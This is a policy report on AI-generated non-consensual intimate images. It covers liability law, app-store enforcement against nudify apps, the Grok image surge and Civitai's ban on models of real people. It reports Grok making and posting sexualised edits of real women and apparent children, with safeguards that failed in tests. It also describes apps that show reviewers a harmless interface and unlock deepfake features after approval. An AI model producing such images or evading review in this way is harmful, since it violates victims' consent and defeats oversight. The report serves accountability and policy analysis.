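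Proving a defect is also difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defective product has usually gone wrong, but an undressing app that produces a fake nude has worked as designed. The neighbour's best argument may be the ban on such tools that the EU added to the AI Act in 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, courts must presume that it is defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. But no court has decided whether the ban is such a requirement.

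### Whom the neighbour could sue in Europe

Suppose the neighbour has a diagnosed illness and lives in a country that has adopted the directive, and a company has also put the hobbyist's adapter behind a paid website.

| Defendant | Strict liability under the directive | Other civil claims | What the neighbour could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No | Yes, for deliberate wrongdoing and misuse of personal data | The hobbyist's own money, after identification |
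| Base-model developer | Possible for a commercial release from December 9, 2026, but doubtful | Negligence, with difficulty | Full damages in theory, probably nothing |
| Hub that only stores the file | No | Possible if it ignores a complaint | Usually removal of the file, seldom money |
| Paid app | Yes, if the court finds a defect | Yes | Full damages, if the company has assets within reach |

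The hobbyist deliberately collected a neighbour's photographs and published an adapter, so negligence is a poor description of the conduct. The neighbour can use national laws on privacy and personal image, which the directive leaves untouched. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can also apply. It exempts purely personal or household activity, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal data on the open internet is not household activity, so the hobbyist is not exempt. The GDPR also allows compensation for distress without a medical diagnosis. The obstacles are identifying the hobbyist and recovering the money, since household liability insurance normally excludes deliberate harm and there may be no insurer to pay.

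The neighbour would argue against the developer that a generator without basic safeguards is less safe than the public may expect. The adapter would help prove which model made the pictures, because it works only with the base model it fits. With the pictures alone, this may be impossible to prove. The developer can reply that the model was not defective when released and that someone else added the dangerous part. In a negligence claim, the neighbour would also have to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken.

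A distributor can become liable if it fails to name a manufacturer or supplier within a month of the victim's request. The EU extended this rule to online platforms where consumers buy from traders, but only if the platform gives the average consumer the impression that it is the seller or controls the trader. The rule doesn't cover a hub that stores a hobbyist's free file, since there is no trader or sale. Other EU law generally protects a host from liability for its users' files until it knows about the illegal content. But a hub that runs the adapter on its own servers and charges for pictures is in much the same position as the paid app.

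The company behind the paid app is the easiest to sue, because the app is a commercial product and the directive protects any injured person, including one who never used it. The customer's part in making the picture does not reduce the company's liability if the app was defective. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, but a website that deals directly with users from abroad may have neither. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody is liable or those liable are insolvent.

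### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

National law still governs negligence claims. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

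The proposal partly covered private individuals. The presumption would have applied to someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions. Loading an adapter trained to depict a real person might have met that test. But the proposal would have done little to help identify an anonymous user, because its disclosure rules concerned high-risk systems, and image generators are not ordinarily classed as high-risk.

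The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so it can't replace a liability law.

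### American claims and the immunity of platforms

In the United States, strict product liability is mostly state law and generally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products, so it doesn't cover the hobbyist either. The neighbour could instead sue for deliberate wrongs, such as intentionally causing severe emotional distress. A court can let the neighbour sue an unnamed defendant and order the hub to hand over account details, but these may lead only to a disposable email address.

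In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbot expressed. The judge also let the claim against Google proceed as one against a component supplier, because the mother alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on either question.

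In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. That December the estate of Suzanne Adams, who had not used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her.

These cases help the neighbour only a little. They concern deaths, whereas American courts restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm. The defendants also ran their own services or allegedly helped to build one. The publisher of an open-weight model may have had no contact with the person who made the adapter, and publishing a file is much weaker evidence of participation than helping to integrate it.

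Hubs can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A hub can argue that this covers a user's adapter, even if the hub has ignored the neighbour's complaints. The protection is less secure if the hub generates the picture itself, because it has then helped to create the content. Section 230 does not protect a developer from claims about its own model.

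Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, which may cover a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on this exception to let the television presenter Karen Hepp sue Facebook under a Pennsylvania statute over advertisements that used her photograph. The federal appeals court for the western states applies the exception only to federal intellectual property law, so the same state-law claim would fail there. The Pennsylvania statute protects likenesses with commercial value against commercial or advertising use. A private person whose face appears in a free adapter would struggle to show either commercial value or commercial use.

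Congress has considered bills that would change these rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. It could also treat someone who deploys a system as its developer if they substantially modified it. A 2023 Senate bill would have removed Section 230 immunity from claims involving generative AI.

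### Would liability make developers careful?

Supporters of developer liability argue that it would make developers take more care to prevent harm by hobbyists. A developer that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to filter its training data, test for abuse or delay a release. A lawsuit against an anonymous hobbyist may deter nobody. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much a developer can foresee and prevent before it publishes the weights.

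Foreseeability is a weaker objection than it was in 2022. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm and the class of victim, so the developer need not have heard of the neighbour. *Deepfakes on Demand* documented tens of thousands of adapters on one hub for generating images of real people. A developer that releases a capable image generator now can hardly claim that it could not foresee someone training it on a private person's face.

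The objection about intervening crimes is stronger. The person who makes the fake nude chooses to do it, often illegally, and courts hesitate to make one party pay for another's crime. American law makes an exception when the likelihood of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Under the EU directive, a third party's act, such as a hacker exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce liability for a defective product. But the developer may deny that the product was defective, citing a recital that describes foreseeable use as "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That recital concerns a presumption about obvious malfunctions, so it does not settle the question for every claim.

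The effect on open release can be put in a simple model. Suppose a model is worth V to society before counting harm, its developer captures a share s of that value, and the expected harm is H. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it profits from release only if

sV > H,

whereas society benefits whenever V > H. Take invented figures of $10 million for V, 10% for s and $2 million for H. The developer would gain $1 million and pay $2 million, so it would keep the model private, although release would have left society $8 million better off. A company that sells access usually captures a larger share, so strict liability discourages free release more than paid access. With no liability, however, the developer would publish the same model even if H were $20 million.

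A negligence rule reduces this problem. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A developer that takes every such precaution does not pay for the harm that remains. Negligence is a better basis than strict liability for suing developers of open-weight models, because they cannot control the model after release. Strict liability is better suited to a paid app, because the company runs the model and can block further harmful images.

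Strict liability can also miss important developers. The EU's strict liability rules do not cover a non-profit group that publishes a model outside any commercial activity, and a company might try to release its own model through such a group.

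## App stores, Grok and paid undressing apps

The company behind a paid undressing app is the easiest defendant for the neighbour to sue and the easiest to put out of business. It needs an app store or web host, a way to take money and usually somewhere to advertise, and any of these suppliers can drop it without going to court. During 2026, campaigners, journalists and a city attorney pressed Apple and Google to drop such apps, so the two app stores show how well commercial pressure works on nudifiers.

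### How a store admits, bills and removes an app

A developer who wants to sell on Apple's App Store signs a contract, pays an annual fee, answers a questionnaire that determines the app's age rating and submits the app for review. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* tell developers to switch on any servers the app relies on so that reviewers can try every feature. Once Apple approves the app, it appears in search results, and the developer can pay to advertise it there. Customers generally buy subscriptions and credits through the store, which keeps up to 30% of the price. If an app breaks the rules, Apple can demand a fix, remove the app or expel the developer. Google's Play Store works in much the same way.

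The contract has no revenue threshold, so it binds an individual with a free app as firmly as a large company. But it covers only apps distributed through the store. In its guidelines, Apple advises people who have built an app just for family and friends to install it directly on their devices, which is free. It also points developers who dislike the rules to the open internet. In the EU and Japan, developers can use other marketplaces, where Apple enforces only some of its guidelines. In the spring 2026 version, these included the ban on hidden features but not the ban on pornography.

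Apple and Google both prohibited nudifiers in their app stores before 2026. Google's policy explicitly banned "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. Apple relied on a general ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material" until October 16, 2026, when it added two more specific rules. One requires apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Under the other, developers who show reviewers a harmless app and unlock an undressing feature after approval can lose their developer account as well as the app.

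Apple routinely expels developers. It closed 193,000 developer accounts last year for all reasons combined, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*. But an expelled developer may be able to return under another name.

### Counting the apps

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, published three counts of undressing apps in 2026. For each count, staff searched the app stores, downloaded apps and tested whether they could undress fictional women in AI-generated pictures. When an app had no free features, the January and April counts relied on the templates it advertised. The download and revenue figures are lifetime estimates for each app from the firm AppMagic.

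| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Terms for undressing, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms, on a 13-year-old's accounts |
| Apps that qualified | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple, 38 of them on both | 20 of 49 on Google, 18 of 46 on Apple | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

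The January figures, from Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, cover 64 different apps, which averaged 11 million downloads each. The October average was 41 million. The October search, described in Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), included ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor", so it probably picked up popular general-purpose editors that can also undress people. AppMagic's totals include every customer of these editors, most of whom may never have used them to undress anyone. The rise from $122 million to $3.9 billion is therefore very weak evidence of growth in undressing.

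Campaigners have nevertheless used the larger figure. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes the $3.9 billion as revenue that Apple and Google made, but it is the apps' revenue. At 30%, the stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion, much of it from harmless editing. The same calculation for the January list gives at most $35 million.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as undressing. The Tech Transparency Project's January list included apps that would put a woman in a bikini but not show her naked. One developer's lawyer replied that Google had investigated the developer's app after that report and found it complied with every policy. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown ran a narrower test of whether face-swapping apps would make intimate fakes. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that 109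 of the 155 apps did so and 16 refused only some attempts, which leaves 30 that refused every time. This is better evidence that the stores' reviews miss the problem, because the researchers tested a whole category of ordinary apps rather than the results of searches for undressing tools.

### What happened when someone complained

After the January report, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, after another list, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. Some developers also changed their apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* describes new tests of three apps from the January list, which no longer produced nudity but still produced bikini images. Another app, for fitting clothes, had shown a woman naked from the waist up, and its Polish developer tightened the filters within days of hearing from the researchers.

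These businesses had something to lose, and they responded quickly, but the stores mostly acted after an outsider had sent them a list of apps. In April, both stores were also selling ads for nudifiers, and their search suggestions led to more of them. In October, apps the stores had deleted still worked on phones that already had them.

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, threatened Apple and Google with legal action. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) reports that he demanded the removal of eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's. Chiu cited a California law that covers businesses that knowingly facilitate or recklessly assist the making of sexual deepfakes, and argued that the companies had processed payments for illegal purchases after almost a year of warnings. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають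 видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that the letters gave them 28 days to reply. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. Such a law makes ignoring complaints legally risky, but it depends on knowledge, so a store has a weaker duty towards apps that nobody has reported yet.

### Apps that change after approval

In November 2026 the magazine WIRED and AI Forensics, a European non-profit, described a network of apps built to get past app store review. The apps offered pet portraits, hairstyles or language lessons. Once installed, an app sent a server data that included where the user had come from. The server then made the app load either its innocent interface or a web page for making sexual deepfakes. One apparent trigger for the deepfake page was arriving through an ad on Facebook or Instagram, according to Bot Mutiny's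 *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026). A reviewer who opened the same app from the store would see pet portraits.

AI Forensics traced 444 linked apps through the configuration data of related websites, including many apps that were no longer available. On September 11, 2026, only 27 were in Google's store and 21 in Apple's, according to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). Apple removed 19 after WIRED sent it the web domains involved, and said the apps had followed its rules at the time of review.

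*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) traces the network to a company in Hong Kong. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it banned the operator in 2025, but AI Forensics has identified more than 84,000 advertisements matching the network's pattern since January 2026. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the domains, but losing one account does little harm to an operator that can open thousands.

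Apple's new rule against changing an app after approval covers this conduct exactly. Enforcing it is harder because the harmful part is on the developer's server. A store would have to test apps repeatedly after approval and reach them as ordinary customers do, including through their advertisements.

### Websites, and the European Commission's requests

Many nudifiers operate through websites rather than app stores. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 85 nudifier websites and found that they had averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous half-year. It estimated that 18 of them took in $2.6 million to $18.4 million over six months, or up to about $36 million a year. It calculated this by multiplying traffic, subscription prices and an assumed share of visitors who pay. The range is wide mainly because outsiders do not know how many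 visitors pay. Some of the money may go to fraudsters. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found 4,431 advertisements, some of which appeared to lead to services that took customers but did not deliver the promised pictures.

On December 2, 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudifiers began to apply, the European Commission formally requested information about nudifiers from Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's search engine and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* describes app stores as "often the main way users access these apps" and search engines as another route. The Commission made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law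 on online platforms. Such a request is an early step that may lead to an investigation, and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

The Commission's statement concerns apps and gives no figures, so it does not show that stores matter more than websites. A survey of young people offers some evidence that they do. The child-protection group Thorn published the survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2025. Only about 24 of them (2%) admitted making a deepfake nude, and they commonly named app stores, search engines and social media as ways they found the tools. Advertising data suggest that websites matter more. In Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, most of the advertisers sent people to websites, and only three led to apps in the two stores. But advertisements may overstate the importance of websites, because a site that cannot appear in a store's search results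 has more need to advertise.

### Suing the operators

San Francisco had already sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites in August 2024, after the sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten had closed or blocked visitors from California, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. That is a good result for a single city's lawyers, but the market survived the loss of several of its largest sites, since Indicator published an audit of 85 websites in July 2025.

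When a New Jersey teenager was 14, a classmate used a nudifier to make fake nudes from her photographs. In October 2025 she sued the company behind it with help from a clinic at Yale Law School. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it, which makes it difficult even to deliver the court papers. Both main app stores had removed the service and most social networks had banned it, but it continued to operate through its website and a Telegram bot, where a user sends a photograph and receives the fake in the same chat.

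In June 2025 Meta also sued Joy Timeline HK, a Hong Kong company, to stop it advertising nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram after the company had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks. A judgment against one company does not bind others. While Indicator was checking which advertisements Meta had taken down, it found that the operator of one blocked website had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts.

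The law plainly covers the operators of paid undressing apps. But like anonymous hobbyists, they are hard for courts to reach, because they use shell companies, disposable accounts and servers abroad. Unlike hobbyists, they have to stay visible to customers. Each time they move to a new name or a messaging bot, they lose search ranking, reviews and some of their subscribers.

### Grok

The largest documented surge of sexualised images came from a well-known company with a fixed address. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X that generates images with a closed model. In late December 2025, X introduced a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. People used the button, and public replies to Grok, to alter photographs of women and some children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the edited images publicly, often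 directly beneath the victim's own photograph, so it distributed the images as well as making them.

AI Forensics collected about 20,000 pictures that Grok made between December 25 and January 1, and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour.

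The New York Times estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper used AI models to classify a large part of them and concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. It found that 65% were sexualised, which scales up to 3 million, and that about 100 appeared to sexualise children, which scales up to about 23,000.

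| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Sexualised images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | January 5–6 | Suggestive or undressed images | 161,000 |
| The New York Times | December 31–January 8 | Sexualised images of women | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 273,000 |

Chance in the sampling cannot explain the gap between the last two. For a random sample of n images in which a share p is sexualised, the usual 95% margin of error is

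1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the 95% margin of sampling error is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images out of 4.6 million. The gap of 1.2 million must therefore come mostly from the definitions and the classifiers, since the Center counted men and children as well as women and covered two more days.

None of the estimates measures NCII specifically. The Center did not examine users' prompts, so its total includes pictures of invented people and of users who asked for edits of themselves. Many of the images showed swimwear, which some laws on intimate images do not cover. The estimates also count images rather than victims, and one woman can appear in hundreds of pictures, so Sherman's figure of 3.5 million people does not follow from any of them. Still, if only one in ten images in the lowest total were a non-consensual picture of a real person, one service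 would have produced 180,000 such pictures in nine days.

### What changed at X

On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies to Grok, and the number of images fell sharply. Critics objected that X was charging for the abuse. Payment linked each request to a card, which would help an investigator, but it did not protect the women in the pictures. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations that month.

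Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove Grok from the App Store, and approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). Two governments had cut off access to Grok, and Apple could have done the same to every iPhone customer. So many threats arrived within a few weeks that it is impossible to say which one worked.

The new safeguards often failed at first. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. By the time of the Tech Transparency Project's April report, Grok's own apps were refusing to undress women in uploaded photographs. But a Tokyo developer's chat app, which sent users' requests to Grok's model, still produced a topless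 picture. The developer said it had not known the model could do this, and it tightened the settings.

Lawsuits followed more slowly. In late November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, over Grok's sexualised images. X had already changed the product under pressure within about three weeks, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

### Paid apps built on free models

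Some paid nudifiers are only partly commercial. San Francisco's 2024 complaint described websites that relied on open-source image generators that others had fine-tuned to produce pornography. The companies behind such sites are the application builders in Kamachee and colleagues' supply chain, and they may charge for the work of a modifier who was paid nothing. A builder that needs a new feature can look for one on a hub instead of paying for research.

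Operators seldom disclose which model they use, so the number of paid apps that work this way is uncertain. Some, such as the Tokyo app, rent a closed model instead. If a regulator steps in, the supplier of a closed model can tighten its filters for every app that depends on it, or close the accounts of those that misuse it. But an operator with its own copy of an open-weight model can move the file to another host and reopen under a new name.

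It can also be hard to tell commercial sellers from hobbyists. Several apps in the Tech Transparency Project's reports list an individual as the developer, and some of the contact addresses did not work. Many of the apps let users make a few pictures for free, supported by advertisements, so blocking payments would not stop every image. Most legal tests would treat these developers as commercial, but some may be little larger than a hobbyist who uploads adapters. The store can still remove their apps, because its contract with developers applies whatever the size of the business.

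### The commercial share of NCII

Researchers have partial counts of the non-consensual images made with commercial services but almost no data on those made at home with free models, so they cannot reliably estimate the commercial share. Oh's monitoring found that five leading deepfake websites together averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, while Grok produced 6,700 an hour. But the websites show only what users choose to post, so no count includes images that someone makes at home and keeps or sends to a few classmates.

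The cost of computing can't put a useful limit on H either. A home graphics card that makes a picture in five seconds could make 17,280 a day, and twelve such cards running continuously would match the 200,000 sexualised images a day that The New York Times attributed to Grok. A handful of hobbyists could in principle make as many images as a global service while harming far fewer people. Counting victims and recording which tool made each image would be more informative, but police and helplines often cannot identify the tool from the image alone.

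The evidence is therefore too thin to estimate hobbyists' share of the harm as a percentage. It shows that in early January 2026 one commercial service produced sexualised images on a scale that nobody has documented for hobbyists, and that commercial apps and websites give millions of people access to similar tools. This is strong evidence that hobbyists don't account for most of the harm, but weaker evidence that their contribution is small, because some of the businesses depend on models that hobbyists modified.

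The share probably also differs by type of abuse. A teenager who wants one fake nude of a classmate has little reason to train a model when an app can make the image in seconds, so removing the apps would hinder many such users. Someone who wants hundreds of pictures of a neighbour, in scenes that a paid app would refuse, has more reason to use an adapter at home, and app stores have no contract with that person that they could end.

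## Civitai and the card companies

An adapter has to be hosted on someone's server before strangers can download it. Until 2025 that server usually belonged to Civitai, the American hub where *Deepfakes on Demand* found tens of thousands of models of real people. Civitai is a company with investors and bills to pay, and in May 2025, days after losing its card processor, it banned all models of real people. Pressure on a business led to the removal of files that volunteers were giving away, although some of them soon turned up elsewhere.

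### What Civitai hosted

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell used Civitai's public data interface to collect the 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. A much smaller number of models on Hugging Face brought the total to almost 35,000 models. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new open-weight image generator that was easier to customise came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

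Many of the people shown were not celebrities in the ordinary sense. More than 1,000 of the models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. Demand was also spread across thousands of files. The 100 most popular models, 97 of which depict women, account for 1.43 million downloads. That is just under 10% of the total, so deleting all 100 would have left most of the trade intact.

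Uploaders choose their own tags, so Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a second set of models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models named after either of two popular families of image generator and excluded those with little use, which left 15,349. They counted a model as a deepfake if its name or description referred to a real person or to a role that person had played. About 2,080 models qualified, and 96% depicted women.

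| Models of real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Older generator family (from 2022) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Newer generator (from August 2024) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The Civitai sample contained only adapters, which may explain part of the difference between the two hubs. But this restriction can't explain the difference between the two generators on Civitai, where 44% of the newer generator's adapters in December 2024 depicted real people.

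The tags are poor evidence of what the models were for. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were also tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site but allowed models that could make them. An uploader who illustrated an adapter with clothed portraits was within the rules. Sexual use was probably more common than the tags suggest, but nobody can say by how much, because the researchers made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, and a download may lead to thousands of pictures or none.

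During the research, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators. But a separate team arrived at nearly the same count. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 231,252 models and more than 40 million images from Civitai. They used the site's own "person of interest" marker instead of the "Celebrity" tag, and found it on 33,804 adapters, about 15% of all adapters on the site.

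Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the person each file depicts. They kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. The resulting list had 8,243 people, and actors were the largest group for both sexes. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would have missed an adapter of the neighbour.

Wagner and Cetinic also found that the share of images rated unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That share seems to include everything above the mildest of five ratings, so it covers revealing clothes as well as explicit sex. Many of the images show invented characters. The site was coming to depend on adult material, most of it lawful, before the card companies acted.

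Neither study could include adapters that people kept private. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that its users had trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024. That is about twice the 221,304 adapters from all years that Wagner and Cetinic found on its public pages in January 2025. Many of the missing adapters may be failed attempts, but the public collection was evidently only part of what people were making.

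### Who earned money from the models

The uploaders earned almost nothing from Civitai. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models totaled $1,500, or about a hundredth of a cent per download.

Users could also offer a reward, or bounty, for a model or picture made to order. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most asked for an adapter. The researchers identified 323 requests for depictions of real people, of which 289 were for depictions of women. The average reward was $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, and the rewards totalled about $27,000. The true total is higher because some customers arranged further payments in the comments, but the sums were small for most of the people involved.

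A minority of uploaders did business on other sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 models advertised on eight hubs as offering content that the hubs' own rules prohibit or restrict, mainly sexual content and copyrighted characters. More than a fifth of the models linked to outside sites, most often ones that sell subscriptions or downloads. One group behind 668 models displayed 914 completed commissions. Card companies could put pressure on those sales directly, but they could do nothing to a person who uploaded an adapter of an actress for free.

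Civitai itself needed money to store and deliver large files and to run graphics cards for customers who wanted to make pictures on the site. By November 2024 it had at least 12 million visitors a month. It had raised more than $5 million from investors, and it covered these costs partly by selling memberships and Buzz to people who paid by card.

A card payment passes through a processor, a company that handles the transaction for the merchant under rules set by networks such as Visa and Mastercard. A processor that breaks those rules can lose access to the networks, so it has good reason to drop a risky merchant. Once Civitai's processor threatened the site's income, the unpaid uploaders were affected too, because Civitai controlled the pages where they shared their work.

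### The rule changes of 2025

Civitai's own attempts to restrict deepfakes had been weak. In August 2024 it prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues continued to find them. The site's standard notice telling users to keep depictions of a real person clean and non-commercial was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual deepfake requests. Suppliers had sometimes forced stricter controls on it. 404 Media, an American technology news site, reported that OctoML, which provided computing for Civitai's image generator, put its own filter on every picture after press reports of abuse.

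On April 23, 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several sexual fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* adds that the site stopped creators from earning money from content about real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai still allowed models of real people.

These concessions did not satisfy the processor. On May 20 Civitai announced that card payments would stop on May 23, and urged customers to buy annual memberships while they could. The processor left a day early and without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and to have a new card processor the following month.

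The ban on models of real people followed within days. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the change that week. It also gave new AI rules in the United States and Europe as a reason, but those rules set no deadline that week, while the company was losing card sales every day.

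The new rule was simpler to apply than the old ones because a moderator only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person, not whether it was meant for pornography. In principle, the rule covers a model of the neighbour, but a moderator would be unlikely to recognise the neighbour's face.

A second hub, Tensor.Art, soon followed. In July 2025 it announced a "temporary" restriction on pornographic models and models of celebrities, citing mandatory requirements from credit card organisations. It also switched off a feature for importing models from Civitai, which it blamed for drawing it into the controversy, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

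Civitai survived by dividing its business. In October 2025 it turned a cleaner version of the site into a separate platform with its own currency and card payments (Civitai, 2025). In April 2026 the main address became the clean site and adult material moved to a second one, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) says that the adult site accepts only cryptocurrency, but Sogni competes for Civitai's users. Civitai had closed to British visitors in July 2025, which Wagner and Cetinic's source lists under the UK's Online Safety Act.

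Civitai therefore kept its adult business, but its users had to pay in a less convenient way. It gave up the models of real people, which had drawn millions of downloads but little direct revenue.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a count by Wagner and Cetinic cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This fits the earlier figures. At 2,400 new models a month, the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" would have grown to about 46,000 by the end of May, and not every uploader used the tag.

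Users had started saving the files before the ban. In early May, when Civitai warned that its rules would have to change, some began organising on the chat service Discord. Hundreds joined, and they copied models to Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model", so a search there for an actress's name would not find her adapter. The archivists also ran a separate website where users could look up a deleted model and follow a link to the copy.

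Hashes made it possible to trace the copies. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever they are named. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models with their hashes. Using that list and the archivists' own website, the reporter found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, which did not answer requests for comment. A hub could automatically check every upload against the same list. This would catch exact copies but miss slightly altered files, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.

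No published study has tracked those 5,000 files individually, but the archive was still working a year later. In data through May 31, 2026, Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but people could still reach through an archive site. They also traced 3,820 archived files to 942 collections on Hugging Face belonging to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections had no description or an empty one. These figures cover every kind of model in the study, so they don't measure how many of the 5,000 survived.

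Wang and colleagues also found that, of the models in their data added to the archive site in April 2025, 79% were added on April 24, the day after Civitai's first rule change. They describe this as a sudden migration, which is too strong because the archive copies and links to models, and only 12% of its models in the study had disappeared from their original hub. The number of new rule-breaking models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but this is little evidence of the effect of the ban on real people, which came near the end of May and covered a small part of what the study counted.

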